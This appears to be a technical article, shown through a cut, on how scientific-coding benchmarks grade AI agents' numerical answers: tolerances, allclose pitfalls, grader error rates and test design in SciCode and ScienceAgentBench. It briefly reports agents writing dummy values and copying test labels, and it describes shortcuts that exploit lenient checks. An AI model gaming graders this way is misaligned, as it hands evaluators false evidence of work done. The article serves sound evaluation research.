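# How Scientific-Coding Benchmarks Grade Numerical Answers from AI Agents

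## How an automatic grader turns a number into a pass or a fail

Scientific-coding benchmarks are sets of research tasks that measure how well AI systems do computational science. One task may ask for a function that builds the energy matrix of a crystal lattice, and another may ask for the number of cell clusters in a sequencing dataset. The system under test is often an agent, meaning a language model that can write code, run it, read the output and try again. When the agent finishes, a second program, the grader, marks the submission as a pass or a fail.

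The grader compares the submitted number with a stored answer, the reference value, and rarely requires an exact match. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so two correct programs that add the same terms in a different order can print slightly different results. TU Berlin's *Testing Scientific Code*, a course text, explains that the size of the discrepancy depends on the computation's condition number, which measures how much small errors in the input grow in the output. Its examples check the product of a random 5 × 5 matrix and its inverse to within 10⁻¹², but allow a relative error of 1% in the inverse of an 8 × 8 Hilbert matrix, which is known for its high condition number. The largest difference from the reference value that still passes is called the tolerance, and the set of passing values is called the acceptance window.

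### From submission to score

A submission must get through several stages before the grader compares its answer with the reference value, and it can fail at any of them for reasons that have little to do with the science.

To pass, code has to run. In the version of *SciCode* in Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation suite, the grader runs each submitted function in an isolated container and by default stops it after five minutes. *ScienceAgentBench* (2024), a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, gives a success score of zero to any program that crashes or fails to save its output under the correct file name. In *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended scientific analysis, Kimi-K3 successfully ran 79.0% of its cases and Qwen3.8-Max 47.0%. The benchmark counts the remaining cases as zero because an average over only the successful runs would partly reflect which cases each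 model finished.

Sometimes the grading environment causes the failure. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) graded submissions under an older and a newer set of Python libraries. The older set lacked the plotting library matplotlib, which one SciCode problem loads at the start of every step, so every step of that problem failed there regardless of the model's code.

An answer can pass only if the required file or field exists. *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 394 tasks on single-cell sequencing data, requires the agent to write its answer to a file called `eval_answer.json`. The agent scores zero if the file is missing and fails if a field is missing, but the grader ignores extra fields. This is fair only if the task states what the grader checks for. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a problem from an audit of Terminal-Bench,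 a benchmark of command-line tasks. When the tests assume a file path that the task doesn't mention, an agent can fail through no fault of its own.

The grader then has to read the value. This mostly means converting text to a number when the file format is fixed, but it is much harder when the answer is in free text. Zheng and Hsu (2026) showed this in *Grading the Grader*. They ran a data-analysis agent on 153 questions with a single numerical answer, checked every transcript by hand, and judged 72 answers right and 81 wrong. When the software took the last number in the output as the answer, the grader rejected 53 of the 72 right answers. Searching for the passage that shared the most words with the question cut the rejections to 10, and adding a language model that read the whole output cut them to 2. In one case, the agent correctly printed a probability of 0.61, but the software picked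 up the 2 from the line of code that rounded the result to two decimals.

None of these set-ups passed any of the 81 wrong answers. That is reassuring, but it partly reflects how the answers were labeled. One person assigned the labels, saw the automatic grades during part of the work, and used the same 3% tolerance as the language-model grader. A number from the wrong analysis that happened to fall within 3% would therefore have been labeled right too.

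After comparing each value with its reference, the grader combines the results. Anthropic distinguishes binary scoring, in which every check must pass, from weighted scoring, in which the combined score must reach a threshold, and from hybrids of the two. Benchmarks of scientific code often use binary scoring. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao et al., 2024) splits each main problem into a chain of subproblems, each a function to write, and counts the main problem as solved only if every function is correct. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor et al., 2024) likewise requires a correct answer to every question about a paper.

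Under all-or-nothing scoring, grading errors make a correct answer more likely to fail the more parts it has. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct parts, independently of one another. A fully correct answer with three parts, the median in SciCode, then fails about 6% of the time, and one with fifteen parts, the SciCode maximum, fails 26% of the time. The same rule helps catch wrong answers. If the grader accepts one wrong part in five, an answer with two wrong parts passes only 4% of the time. Strict scoring can also produce very low scores. In *SCIRIGOR*, Kimi-K3 had a 79.0% execution rate but scored 35.0% on a softer measure and 1.0% on the strict one.

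### Running the function or reading the number

Graders differ in what they receive, and this matters more for wrong answers than any choice of tolerance. A function-run grader takes code and calls it on inputs of the grader's own. The first test that Inspect Evals gives as an example sets seven physical parameters and then executes this line:

`assert np.allclose(calc_hamiltonian(kx, ky, a, t1, t2, phi, m), target)`

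The model wrote `calc_hamiltonian`, and the benchmark supplies the inputs and `target`. The number being graded is computed only during grading, so the model has to submit a procedure for computing it and cannot copy it from a paper into an answer file.

Incorrect code can still pass if the test inputs are badly chosen. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give the example of relu, a function that returns zero for every negative input. A test that uses only random negative numbers would pass code that always returns zero.

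A reported-value grader, as in CORE-Bench and scBench, reads a number that the agent has written down. The agent may have computed the number, found it in the metadata, recalled it, guessed it or made it up, and the file looks the same in each case. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology, has a named category for runs in which the agent wrote dummy or formulaic values instead of deriving them from the data. Workman and colleagues tried to guard against uncomputed answers in advance by stripping precomputed results from the datasets, attempting each problem using only the metadata and background knowledge, and revising or removing the problems they could solve that way. This makes an uncomputed answer less likely to pass, but the grader still does not check how the agent got the number.

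ScienceAgentBench falls between the two designs. Its grader runs the submitted program and judges the output file from that run, but the program can still save a constant instead of a computed result. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing papers, argues that a matching final output is not enough, so it also checks whether the result comes out again (replay) and where it came from (provenance). On a task about an optical coupler, GPT-6-Astra received full credit for execution but 41.9% for validation.

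### The comparison rules

Write a for the submitted value, b for the reference value and ε for the tolerance. Most numerical graders use one of these rules:

- Absolute: |a − b| ≤ ε
- Relative: |a − b| / |b| ≤ ε
- One-sided: a ≥ m, or a ≤ M, for a fixed bound m or M
- Interval: b − ε₁ ≤ a ≤ b + ε₂, where the two margins may differ

An absolute tolerance suits quantities of known size. One scBench task has a reference value of 12 cell clusters with a tolerance of 2, so any whole number from 10 to 14 passes. A single tolerance works poorly for quantities of very different sizes. Another scBench task asks for the percentages of five blood-cell types and allows an error of five percentage points on each. The reference values include 5.0% for natural killer cells and 0.7% for dendritic cells. An answer that put both at zero would pass if the other three were within tolerance, even though Workman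 and colleagues require every category to pass so that agents cannot ignore rare cell types.

A relative tolerance scales with the reference value. In one of Zheng and Hsu's cases, the agent reported a one-sided p-value of 0.006 where the reference was the two-sided value, 0.012. Their 2% relative tolerance rejects this answer, whereas an absolute tolerance of 0.01 would have accepted it. The relative rule fails when the reference value is zero, because it divides by that value. Zheng and Hsu avoid this by setting a minimum divisor of 10⁻⁹.

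One-sided rules fit questions about direction. For a gene whose activity should fall, with a reference log₂ fold change of −1.25, scBench accepts anything at or below −1.1, so −13 passes as well as −1.3. A test can also be one-sided by accident. If it subtracts the reference from the submission and compares the result with the tolerance without taking the absolute value, every number below the reference passes. Hu and colleagues list a SciCode test in which a misplaced parenthesis had made the tolerance one-sided.

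Workman and colleagues ran each analysis with several valid methods and parameter choices, then set the tolerance to cover the spread of results. This is a sensible way to avoid rejecting good work, but it does not show how many invalid analyses would also fall within the tolerance. Their list of final checks does not include running invalid analyses.

### NumPy's allclose

NumPy is the standard numerical library for Python, and its function `allclose` performs the comparison in the SciCode test above. It combines an absolute and a relative tolerance:

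|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|

By default, according to NumPy's documentation, rtol = 10⁻⁵ and atol = 10⁻⁸. For arrays, the inequality must hold for every pair of elements.

The absolute and relative terms are equal when |b| is 10⁻³. Well above that size, the relative term dominates and the test is fairly strict. Anthropic mentions a CORE-Bench grader that penalized "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The default `allclose` would also reject that answer, because the difference is about 0.005 and the tolerance is about 0.001.

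When the reference value is well below 10⁻³ in size, the absolute term makes up most of the tolerance, and for very small values the test can pass answers that are badly wrong. For a reference value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, the tolerance is 10⁻⁸ plus a negligible 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. A submission of 0 passes, and so does one of −3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which has the wrong sign. A submission of 9 × 10⁻⁹ is thirty times too large, but it also passes because it differs from the reference by only 8.7 × 10⁻⁹. Zero passes for any reference value up to about 10⁻⁸ in size.

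Whether this matters depends on the units. A distance of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the spacing between atoms in a solid, is 0.3 nanometres. When the values are in nanometres, the same default settings require agreement to about five significant digits. NumPy's documentation warns about the problem, giving the example that 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹ count as close, and advises users to choose atol for their use case.

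A related function, NumPy's *assert_allclose*, has different defaults (rtol = 10⁻⁷ and atol = 0). With a reference value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, it rejects all three wrong submissions. But when the reference value is exactly zero, it accepts only exact zero, so a correct program that leaves a rounding residue of 10⁻¹⁷ fails.

The formula also treats its two arguments differently, because the relative term uses only b. With rtol = 0.1 and atol = 0, a submission of 111 fails against a reference of 100, since the difference of 11 exceeds the tolerance of 10. With the arguments swapped, the tolerance is 11.1 and the submission passes. The order of the arguments seldom changes a verdict at the default rtol.

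`allclose` can pass an answer whose shape differs from the reference's. It follows NumPy's broadcasting rules, which stretch a smaller array to fit a larger one before comparing them. A single number can therefore match a whole array if every element is within tolerance of it. If the reference is a 40 × 40 grid of values around 10⁻¹⁰, a function that returns just 0 passes. If shape matters, the grader has to check it separately.

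### Errors in both directions

A rule of this kind always grades the same answer the same way, but that doesn't show that the grade is correct. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a deterministic grading rule that is "reliable and wrong simultaneously", with no second rater who could disagree and so expose the error.

A grader can err in two ways. A false rejection is a correct answer marked wrong, and a false acceptance is a wrong answer marked correct. Here, false acceptances include wrong-analysis matches, which are numbers that fall inside the acceptance window but came from a computation other than the one requested. Two fractions describe how common false acceptances are. The false acceptance share is the fraction of answers marked correct that are false acceptances. The miss rate is the fraction of wrong answers that the grader marks correct. The counts below are invented.

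| | Marked correct | Marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| All answers | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The grader rejects 40 of the 800 correct answers, or 5%. It accepts 80 of the 200 wrong answers, a miss rate of 40%. Those 80 are 9.5% of the 840 answers it accepts, so the false acceptance share may look tolerable.

The gap arises because this agent is usually right, so few of the answers that pass are wrong. Suppose a weaker agent gives 200 correct answers and 800 wrong ones. At the same error rates, the grader passes 190 of the correct answers and 320 of the wrong ones. The miss rate is still 40%, but the false acceptance share is now 63%. A low false acceptance share may therefore reflect a strong agent, and doesn't necessarily mean that the grader is good at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

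The two fractions also require different evidence. Auditing only the passed answers is enough to estimate the false acceptance share but not the miss rate, because it leaves out the 120 wrong answers that the grader caught. Someone who tests the grader on known errors can estimate the miss rate for errors of that kind, but must also know how often agents make them to estimate the share. Zheng and Hsu labelled every answer, so they could compute both fractions, and both were zero. Their samples were small enough that the true values could be higher. The statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n after n cases without an event, so their 81 wrong answers are compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.7%, and the 70 answers that their most lenient grader passed are compatible with a false acceptance share of up to 4.3%.

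## SciCode: running submitted functions on hidden test inputs

SciCode grades Python functions by running them on inputs that are not in the model's prompt. Tian and colleagues assembled it mainly from scripts that scientists had written for their own research and seldom published. The scientists turned this material into 80 main problems, divided into 338 subproblems. Physics supplies 37 of the main problems, and the rest come from mathematics, materials science, chemistry and biology. Fifteen main problems, with 50 subproblems, form a development set. Scores normally cover the other 65 main problems, which contain 288 subproblems.

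### From the prompt to the verdict

The model receives the subproblems of a main problem in order. Each prompt contains the descriptions and code of the earlier steps, a description of the next step, and a function header. The header fixes the function's name and arguments, and a docstring beneath it explains each input and output. The prompt also lists the libraries the solution may use. The model replies with one block of Python containing the new function, without example calls or tests. It gets one attempt and cannot run the code first, so the original SciCode does not measure what an agent can achieve by trial and error.

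According to SciCode's repository, the evaluation software then extracts the code from the reply, saves it and runs it on the test cases. It reads the reference values from a separate data file and usually compares results with `allclose`, using the helper `cmp_tuple_or_list` for functions that return several results. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that rates scientific benchmarks, gave SciCode 5.00 for its software but 4.00 for its specification, noting "Few details on output grading".

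The test inputs are hidden only in that the prompt omits them. SciCode publishes the inputs for one problem on its *Example* page, so those may be in a model's training data.

A subproblem counts as solved if the function passes all its tests. For a main problem, Tian and colleagues require every subproblem and the integrated solution to be correct. In the problem they print in full, the last subproblem asks for the same function as the main problem, so its tests also cover the integration.

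Steps 13.6, 62.1 and 76.2 are exceptions. For these, the software discards the model's answer and inserts prepared code. According to SciCode's *FAQ*, the steps would otherwise allow too many possible solutions, and the results would be inconsistent.

### Numerical tests and domain tests

Tian and colleagues wrote two kinds of test. A numerical test pairs an input with the reference solution's output. A domain test checks the code against something scientists already know, such as a published result or an exact formula.

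The best-known example is the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors. The grid is magnetized below a critical temperature and loses that order above it. In the usual units, Lars Onsager's exact 1944 solution puts the transition near kT/J = 2.269, and a correct simulation should find it there. The number is easy to look up, as SciCode acknowledges, but reproducing it by simulation takes considerable work. If a test checked only the transition temperature, a function that returned the constant 2.269 would pass. The tests on the earlier steps of the simulation make that shortcut much less useful.

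The two kinds of test have different weaknesses. For a simulation of moving atoms, SciCode's *FAQ* suggests a numerical test of the final positions and velocities and a domain test of whether energy and momentum stay constant. A simulation with the wrong force between the atoms can still conserve both, so the domain test would accept it, while the numerical test would reject it. But if the reference solution has the wrong force, the numerical test will pass programs that make the same mistake. The domain test must also use the right law for the set-up. Atoms that bounce off rigid walls exchange momentum with the walls, so a test for constant momentum would reject a correct program.

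Some tests in the corrected release of SciCode by Hu and colleagues check the physics directly. One, for a small sphere held in a laser trap, includes the analytical formula for the sphere's mean-square displacement. Another checks whether a semiconductor alloy's absorption is exactly zero at a wavelength of 850 nanometres. Zero is correct because each photon at that wavelength carries about 1.46 electronvolts, less than the alloy's band gap of 1.67. In other problems, including the one worked through below, scientists checked the reference solution against the published result when they wrote the problem, and the grader compares the model's output with stored numbers.

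### Three rounds of validation

Each problem went through three rounds of review. At least two scientists from the same field first checked the question, the reference code and the domain tests. They could change anything, and they rewrote a couple of problems completely. A scientist from another field then checked whether the question was clear and complete, for instance whether it gave all the physical constants. This reviewer was not responsible for scientific correctness.

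In the last round, GPT-4 wrote solutions to the subproblems and scientists studied its errors. Where necessary, they redesigned the numerical tests "to prevent false positives", meaning wrong code that passes. They could also revise the whole problem if GPT-4's answers revealed an ambiguity.

This check is sensible because it tries the tests on mistakes that a model really makes. Tian and colleagues do not say how many tests they changed as a result, so the round gives no estimate of the miss rate. It also covers only the mistakes of one model from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models may make less obvious ones.

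The round was probably less useful for finding tests that reject correct code, because that requires correct solutions that differ from the reference, and GPT-4 could seldom write them. Its variant GPT-4-Turbo later passed only 22.9% of the test subproblems in the standard setting. SciCode's *FAQ* says that scientists would ideally have solved the problems themselves, but that there were too few scientists to do so. Hu and colleagues later found some tests that were too strict and others that were too lenient.

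### The Haldane problem, test by test

Tian and colleagues print one problem in full. It uses the physicist Duncan Haldane's 1988 model of electrons on a honeycomb lattice, which shows that such a material can have a quantized Hall conductance without an external magnetic field. An integer called the Chern number determines that conductance. The task is to map how the Chern number changes with two parameters, in three steps: write the energy matrix, compute a Chern number from it, and repeat the computation over a grid of parameter values.

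**The energy matrix.** The first function, `calc_hamiltonian`, returns a 2 × 2 matrix for an electron with momentum k:

H = d₀I + d₁σ₁ + d₂σ₂ + d₃σ₃

Here I is the identity matrix, the σs are the three Pauli matrices, and the coefficients are

- d₀ = 2t₂ cos φ · Σ cos(k·bᵢ)
- d₁ = t₁ · Σ cos(k·aᵢ)
- d₂ = t₁ · Σ sin(k·aᵢ)
- d₃ = m − 2t₂ sin φ · Σ sin(k·bᵢ)

The vectors aᵢ point from a site to its three nearest neighbors, and the vectors bᵢ point to next-nearest neighbors. The lattice spacing a sets the length of these vectors. The constants t₁ and t₂ set how easily electrons hop to nearest and next-nearest neighbors, respectively. φ is a phase attached to the longer hop, and m is an energy difference between the two kinds of site.

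The *Example* page lists three tests for this function. All three set t₁, φ and m to 1, and they differ in the other inputs:

| kx | ky | a | t₂ | A mistake that this test alone would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | swapping kx and ky, or leaving out a |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | the wrong sign before the t₂ sin φ term |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | the wrong sign in d₂ |

Together, the tests cover the gaps in each one. When kx = 0, the three sines that multiply t₂ sin φ add up to zero, so a wrong sign in that term has no effect. When ky = 0, d₂ is zero, so its sign has no effect either. A program with the wrong sign in either term fails the test in which kx and ky both equal 1. A program that swaps kx and ky passes that test but fails the other two.

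The three tests can't detect a missing t₁, because t₁ is 1 in all of them and a function that ignores it still returns exactly the right matrices. This is a plausible mistake, because theorists often measure energies in units of t₁ and then drop it from the formulas. The tests would also accept t₁² in place of t₁.

**The Chern number.** The second function divides the range of momenta into small squares of side δ. Around each square it compares the quantum states at neighboring corners and works out a phase, and the sum of these phases divided by 2π gives the Chern number. In theory the result is nonzero when |m/t₂| is less than 3√3·|sin φ|, which is about 4.37 for φ = 1 or −1. The tests cover all three possible values:

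| t₁ | t₂ | φ | m/t₂ | Chern number expected from theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 3.33 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

These test inputs are well chosen. A function that always returns the same number fails, and so does one that uses the upper energy band instead of the lower, because that reverses the sign of the two nonzero values. The ratios 3.33 and 5 lie on either side of the boundary at 4.37, so a program that puts the boundary far from that value also fails.

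The last function maps the phase diagram by computing the Chern number for 40 values of m/t₂ from −6 to 6 and 40 values of φ from −π to π. It returns the 1,600 results and both lists of parameter values. Comparing all of these with the stored arrays should expose a transposed grid or a list missing an endpoint. The three tests use t₁ = 4 with t₂ = 1, t₁ = 5 with t₂ = 1, and t₁ = 1 with t₂ = 0.2. The scientists chose these values to show that the diagram does not depend on t₁ or t₂/t₁, and they observed that it resembles the one in Haldane's paper.

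These later tests do vary t₁, but the true Chern number is the same whether the program uses t₁ = 4 or t₁ = 1. This invariance makes the tests a good check of the physics but unlikely to detect the missing constant.

The test might still catch the mistake from the decimals. The docstring specifies only a number "close to an integer", and the squares do not fit the momentum range exactly. With δ = 2π/200 and a = 1, the range is 115.47 squares wide and 133.33 high. If the reference program simply steps across it, the last squares extend past the edge, and the sum differs from a whole number by a small amount that depends on t₁. For a Chern number of 1, `allclose` tolerates a difference of only about 10⁻⁵, so a discrepancy of 0.001 would make the faulty program fail.

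But then a correct program that shrinks the squares slightly to fit the range, and so returns a value very close to 1, would also fail. If the stored values are whole numbers instead, the program without t₁ can pass every test in the chain. One extra test of the energy matrix with t₁ = 2 would catch the missing t₁ without failing the correct program.

### Settings that change the score

A SciCode score means little without the settings behind it. Tian and colleagues describe three choices.

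SciCode's prompts can include background text, which a scientist wrote for each step that needs it. Without this text, the model is instructed to begin by writing down the relevant science itself. Models score higher with the background, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign that they lack scientific knowledge and reasoning. That probably explains part of the difference, but the background also specifies conventions that the question leaves open. For example, the Haldane question specifies a hexagonal lattice but not its orientation, while the background places one neighbor at (0, a), along the y axis. A model that placed this neighbor along the x axis could write an equally valid energy matrix and fail the tests.

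Evaluators also choose whether the code for earlier steps comes from the model, so that a mistake in the energy matrix carries over into the Chern number, or from the reference solution, so that the score reflects only the current step. With reference code, success rates generally rose with the number of earlier steps supplied, but they dipped at seven and declined after nine. Tian and colleagues suggest that earlier solutions serve as examples and that very long prompts become hard for models to handle. Half of the main problems have three subproblems or fewer, so the results for higher numbers of earlier steps come from few problems, and some of the variation may reflect which problems are that long.

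The remaining choice is whether to report the percentage of subproblems or of main problems solved. The standard setting in the paper uses no background text and the model's own earlier code. The conference version by Tian and colleagues reported these results in 2024, all with the model's own earlier code:

| Model | Main problems, no background | Main problems, with background | Subproblems, no background | Subproblems, with background |
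|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 7.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% | 34.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6% | 12.3% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 9.2% | 25.0% | 35.4% |
| o1-mini | 1.5% | 13.8% | 22.2% | 34.4% |

These scores are now only of historical interest, but they show how much the settings matter. On main problems, o1-preview ranked first without background text and o1-mini with it. Background text still affects scores. On the corrected tests of Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 90.6% of main problems with background and 65.6% without.

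The main-problem percentages also reflect very few solved problems. Each of the 65 problems counts for 1.5 percentage points, so the best result in the standard setting, 7.7%, is five problems. When the SciCode team ran GPT-4o through two versions of its evaluation software, the model solved one main problem in one run and two in the other. Its main-problem score doubled from 1.5% to 3.1%, while its subproblem score moved only from 25.0% to 25.1%. The team attributes such differences to randomness in the model's answers. Subproblem accuracy is steadier, and the research group Epoch AI reports it for current models, but it gives credit for parts of a computation that may not work as a whole.

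### The UK AI Security Institute's version

The institute's Inspect Evals suite runs Tian and colleagues' SciCode benchmark in isolated containers and applies the same all-or-nothing rule. By default it leaves out the background text and uses only the 65 test problems.

Users can change these defaults, and two of the options affect how to read a score. Adding the 15 development problems raises the success rate noticeably, because they are easier on average. Their solutions are also public, so models are more likely to have seen them in training.

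The other option is the five-minute time limit, which can fail slow but correct code, especially in problems that repeat a computation many times. The Haldane phase diagram, for example, needs 1,600 Chern numbers. Computing them involves roughly 576,000 small squares on the coarse grid in its tests, and would involve about 25 million on the finest grid in the previous step's tests. The scientists kept the grid "very rough", giving up some accuracy so that the test would finish sooner.

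## ScienceAgentBench: output files, thresholds and judged figures

The 102 tasks in *ScienceAgentBench* call for whole programs instead of single functions. They come from 44 peer-reviewed papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Nine graduate students adapted them from code released with the papers, and nine subject experts checked them.

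The agent receives an instruction, a preview of the data files and, in some runs, short notes from an expert. It must write one self-contained Python program that does the analysis and saves the result. In one task, the program must calculate the percentage of deforested land within 5.5 km of roads in the Brazilian state of Rondônia and write it to `pred_results/deforestation_rate.csv`, in a column titled `percentage_deforestation`.

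### Running the program and finding its file

The grader detects which packages the program imports, installs them and runs the program. If the program finishes without an error and saves its output under the right file name, the run counts as a valid execution. Each task has its own evaluation script, named in the task's *ScienceAgentBench* dataset entry, which then checks the output against a success criterion. A program without a valid execution automatically fails this check too.

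When a file is in the wrong place, the error may be in the benchmark. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for contradictions between each task's instruction, reference program, evaluation script and software environment. In one task, they found an instruction that gave the wrong save path.

Some newer benchmarks record this kind of failure separately. *HEPTABench* (2026), which covers high-energy physics, checks whether a file is present, is readable and contains the required fields, so its users can tell an unusable submission from an incorrect result. The two rates in ScienceAgentBench only partly separate these cases. A file with a misspelled column name can count as a valid execution that failed its criterion, just like a file with wrong numbers.

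A file left over from an earlier run could also satisfy a check that the file exists. The graders in *PAPERBENCHX* rule this out by deleting all generated outputs, rerunning the submission in a fresh container without network access, and accepting only files from that run.

### The four measures and the best of three runs

Besides the valid execution rate and the success rate, ScienceAgentBench measures code similarity and cost. The similarity score, CodeBERTScore, compares the agent's program with the reference program using a language model's numerical representations of code fragments. If the program succeeds, the grader sets its similarity score to the maximum, because a correct program need not resemble the reference.

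That rule makes the average code-similarity score hard to interpret. In the 2024 results for self-debug, a set-up in which the model runs its program and revises it, the six models averaged between 82.7 and 88.4 out of 100. Without the automatic scores of 100, every model's failed programs average about 80, so almost all the difference between models comes from their success rates.

The developers ran each agent three times on every task and kept the most successful run, breaking ties by valid execution, then code similarity, then lowest cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with self-debug solved 32.4% of tasks when only the best run for each task counted, but averaged 22.9% over its three runs. OpenAI's o1 solved 42.2% by the best-run measure and averaged 27.1%.

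The best-of-three figure shows what an agent can achieve when someone uses the reference answers to pick out the successful attempt. A scientist with a new problem has no reference answers. Taking the best of three runs also makes it more likely that a wrong output will be accepted. If each wrong output has a 5% chance of passing and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three wrong outputs passes is about 14%.

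The reported cost is similarly limited because it covers only the selected run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that run cost $0.057 per task, while all three runs together cost about $0.20.

### A valid execution rate on its own

A high valid execution rate shows that an agent can write code that runs and saves a file in the specified location, but not that the file contains the right answer. The 2024 results below are for the best of three attempts. OpenHands is a general agent framework with a command line and a web browser. In direct prompting, the model writes its program without running it.

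| Model and set-up | Valid execution rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1, direct prompting | 70.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, self-debug | 80.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands | 87.3% | 21.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-debug | 92.2% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-debug with expert notes | 86.3% | 34.3% |

In the fourth row, 94 of the 102 programs ran and saved a file, but only 33 met their criterion, so nearly two thirds of the valid executions were failures. The agents also rank differently by valid execution rate than by success rate. o1 has the lowest valid execution rate in the table but ties for the highest success rate.

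Expert notes raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate but lowered its valid execution rate. The developers explain that the notes recommend specialized tools, which models often misuse, so more programs crash. Without the notes, models sometimes wrote programs that did little, such as saving an empty figure, but still counted as valid because they ran.

Without the success rate, the valid execution rate gives only an upper limit on how many tasks an agent solved. Princeton's leaderboard for *ScienceAgentBench* lists accuracy and cost but no valid execution rate, so a reader cannot tell crashes from wrong answers. The highest accuracy listed is 33.3%, but the entries, all for models from 2025, come from single runs and are not comparable with best-of-three scores.

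### Matching a value or a list

In one psychology task, the program must analyze motion-sensor data from a night's sleep and save three values: when the person fell asleep, when they woke up and their total time asleep. The grading script compares each value with the reference using Python's `math.isclose`, which by default allows a relative difference of only 10⁻⁹. If the script uses the default, a sleep duration of eight hours must be correct to within about 29 microseconds.

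A wrong quantity would almost never pass by chance, and a correct duration in the wrong unit would fail. A wrong analysis could still pass if it gave the same number. For example, a program might report the time between falling asleep and final awakening as the total time asleep, and the two are equal in a night without interruptions. The larger risk is that the strict tolerance fails a reasonable alternative method, such as one that puts the onset of sleep one minute later.

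Other criteria compare lists. One task is to train a model that predicts how strongly drugs bind to proteins, use it to rank antiviral drugs against a COVID-19 target, and save the ranking. The top five must match the reference top five. The ranking has no units, so a program could get every binding strength wrong by a factor of a thousand and still pass. A correct program might also fail, because a newly trained neural network may put two similar drugs in a different order.

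This task also had a flaw in its script. The instruction asked for one SMILES string per line, a text notation for a molecule's structure, but the script looked for drug names. Tu and colleagues print the relevant line:

`if "Foscarnet" in pred[i]`

A correct ranking in the requested format would therefore fail. The test is also too lenient, because it accepts any line that contains the name, even one that lists Foscarnet with ten other drugs.

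The full evaluation scripts are in a password-protected download, which the *ScienceAgentBench* repository asks users not to redistribute. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller view of such scripts. It contains 565 similar tasks, with scripts written by a language model. One task is to compute the Madelung constants of six crystals, numbers that describe the electrostatic energy of an ion in each lattice. The script accepts an error of less than 5% on each constant.

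| Crystal | Reference value | A made-up answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium chloride | 1.7476 | 1.70 |
| Caesium chloride | 1.7627 | 1.70 |
| Zinc oxide, hexagonal | 1.6413 | 1.70 |
| Zinc oxide, cubic | 1.6381 | 1.70 |
| Titanium dioxide | 2.408 | 2.45 |
| Calcium fluoride | 2.5194 | 2.45 |

The last column is an illustration, not something an agent submitted. The constants for sodium chloride and caesium chloride differ by less than 1%, so a program that mixed up the two lattices would still pass with a 5% tolerance.

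### Performance thresholds on held-out data

When a task is to train a predictive model, the script usually can't require one particular set of predictions, so it measures the model's accuracy on data kept out of training and compares the result with a threshold. In the ClinTox task, the program predicts whether a drug is toxic and whether it has US regulatory approval, and the model must reach a ROC-AUC of 0.77. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

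A threshold like this allows different methods to pass. The developers mention tasks where a neural network and a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, both perform well enough. But any value that meets the threshold passes, so a program can pass even if it computes the wrong quantity. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a program that divided all its probabilities by ten would get the same score, even though the instruction asks for probabilities.

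A program could also skip part of the analysis. ClinTox combines approved drugs with drugs that failed clinical trials because of toxicity, so its two labels are nearly opposites. A program could train a model for toxicity alone, subtract each prediction from 1, and save the result as the probability of approval. This program might well pass without the multitask model that the instruction requires. Both examples illustrate such mistakes but don't show how often agents make them.

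An agent that copied the test labels would get a perfect score, so raising the threshold would not prevent this. The developers saw agents do it in early trials. For tasks that involve training a model, they therefore replaced the test labels in the agent's files with dummy values such as −1. Where possible, they also removed five data points from each test set, so that a program that loads the standard public version produces output that doesn't line up with the benchmark's.

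The measure determines which programs a threshold excludes. A program that gives every drug the same score gets a ROC-AUC of 0.5 and fails. An error threshold may be less effective. For a D3-Gym task on how readily polymers crystallize, a script written by hand accepts a mean squared error of up to 350. Moussa and colleagues point out that a model that predicts close to the average for every polymer could have an error of about 300 and pass. The automatically generated script also requires an R² of at least 0.1, so the model must explain at least 10% of the variation. If the variance is 300, the largest acceptable error is then 270, which excludes the near-average model.

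In another D3-Gym task, the program predicts the solubility of molecules and outputs an uncertainty for each prediction. The handwritten script limits the prediction error and requires at least 70% of the true values to lie within two of the program's standard deviations of the predictions. Neither condition limits the size of the uncertainties. A program with adequate predictions could output an uncertainty of 1,000 for every molecule and reach 100% coverage, although the task requires calibrated uncertainties.

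Two reasonable scripts can thus disagree about the same output. To measure how often this happens, Moussa and colleagues compared handwritten and automatically generated scripts for 50 tasks, using 424 solutions from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The verdicts matched for 87.5% of the solutions. The generated scripts rejected 91.0% of the solutions that the handwritten scripts rejected and accepted 66.1% of those that the handwritten scripts accepted.

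The percentages imply the following counts:

| | Generated script accepts | Generated script rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten script accepts | 39 | 20 | 59 |
| Handwritten script rejects | 33 | 332 | 365 |

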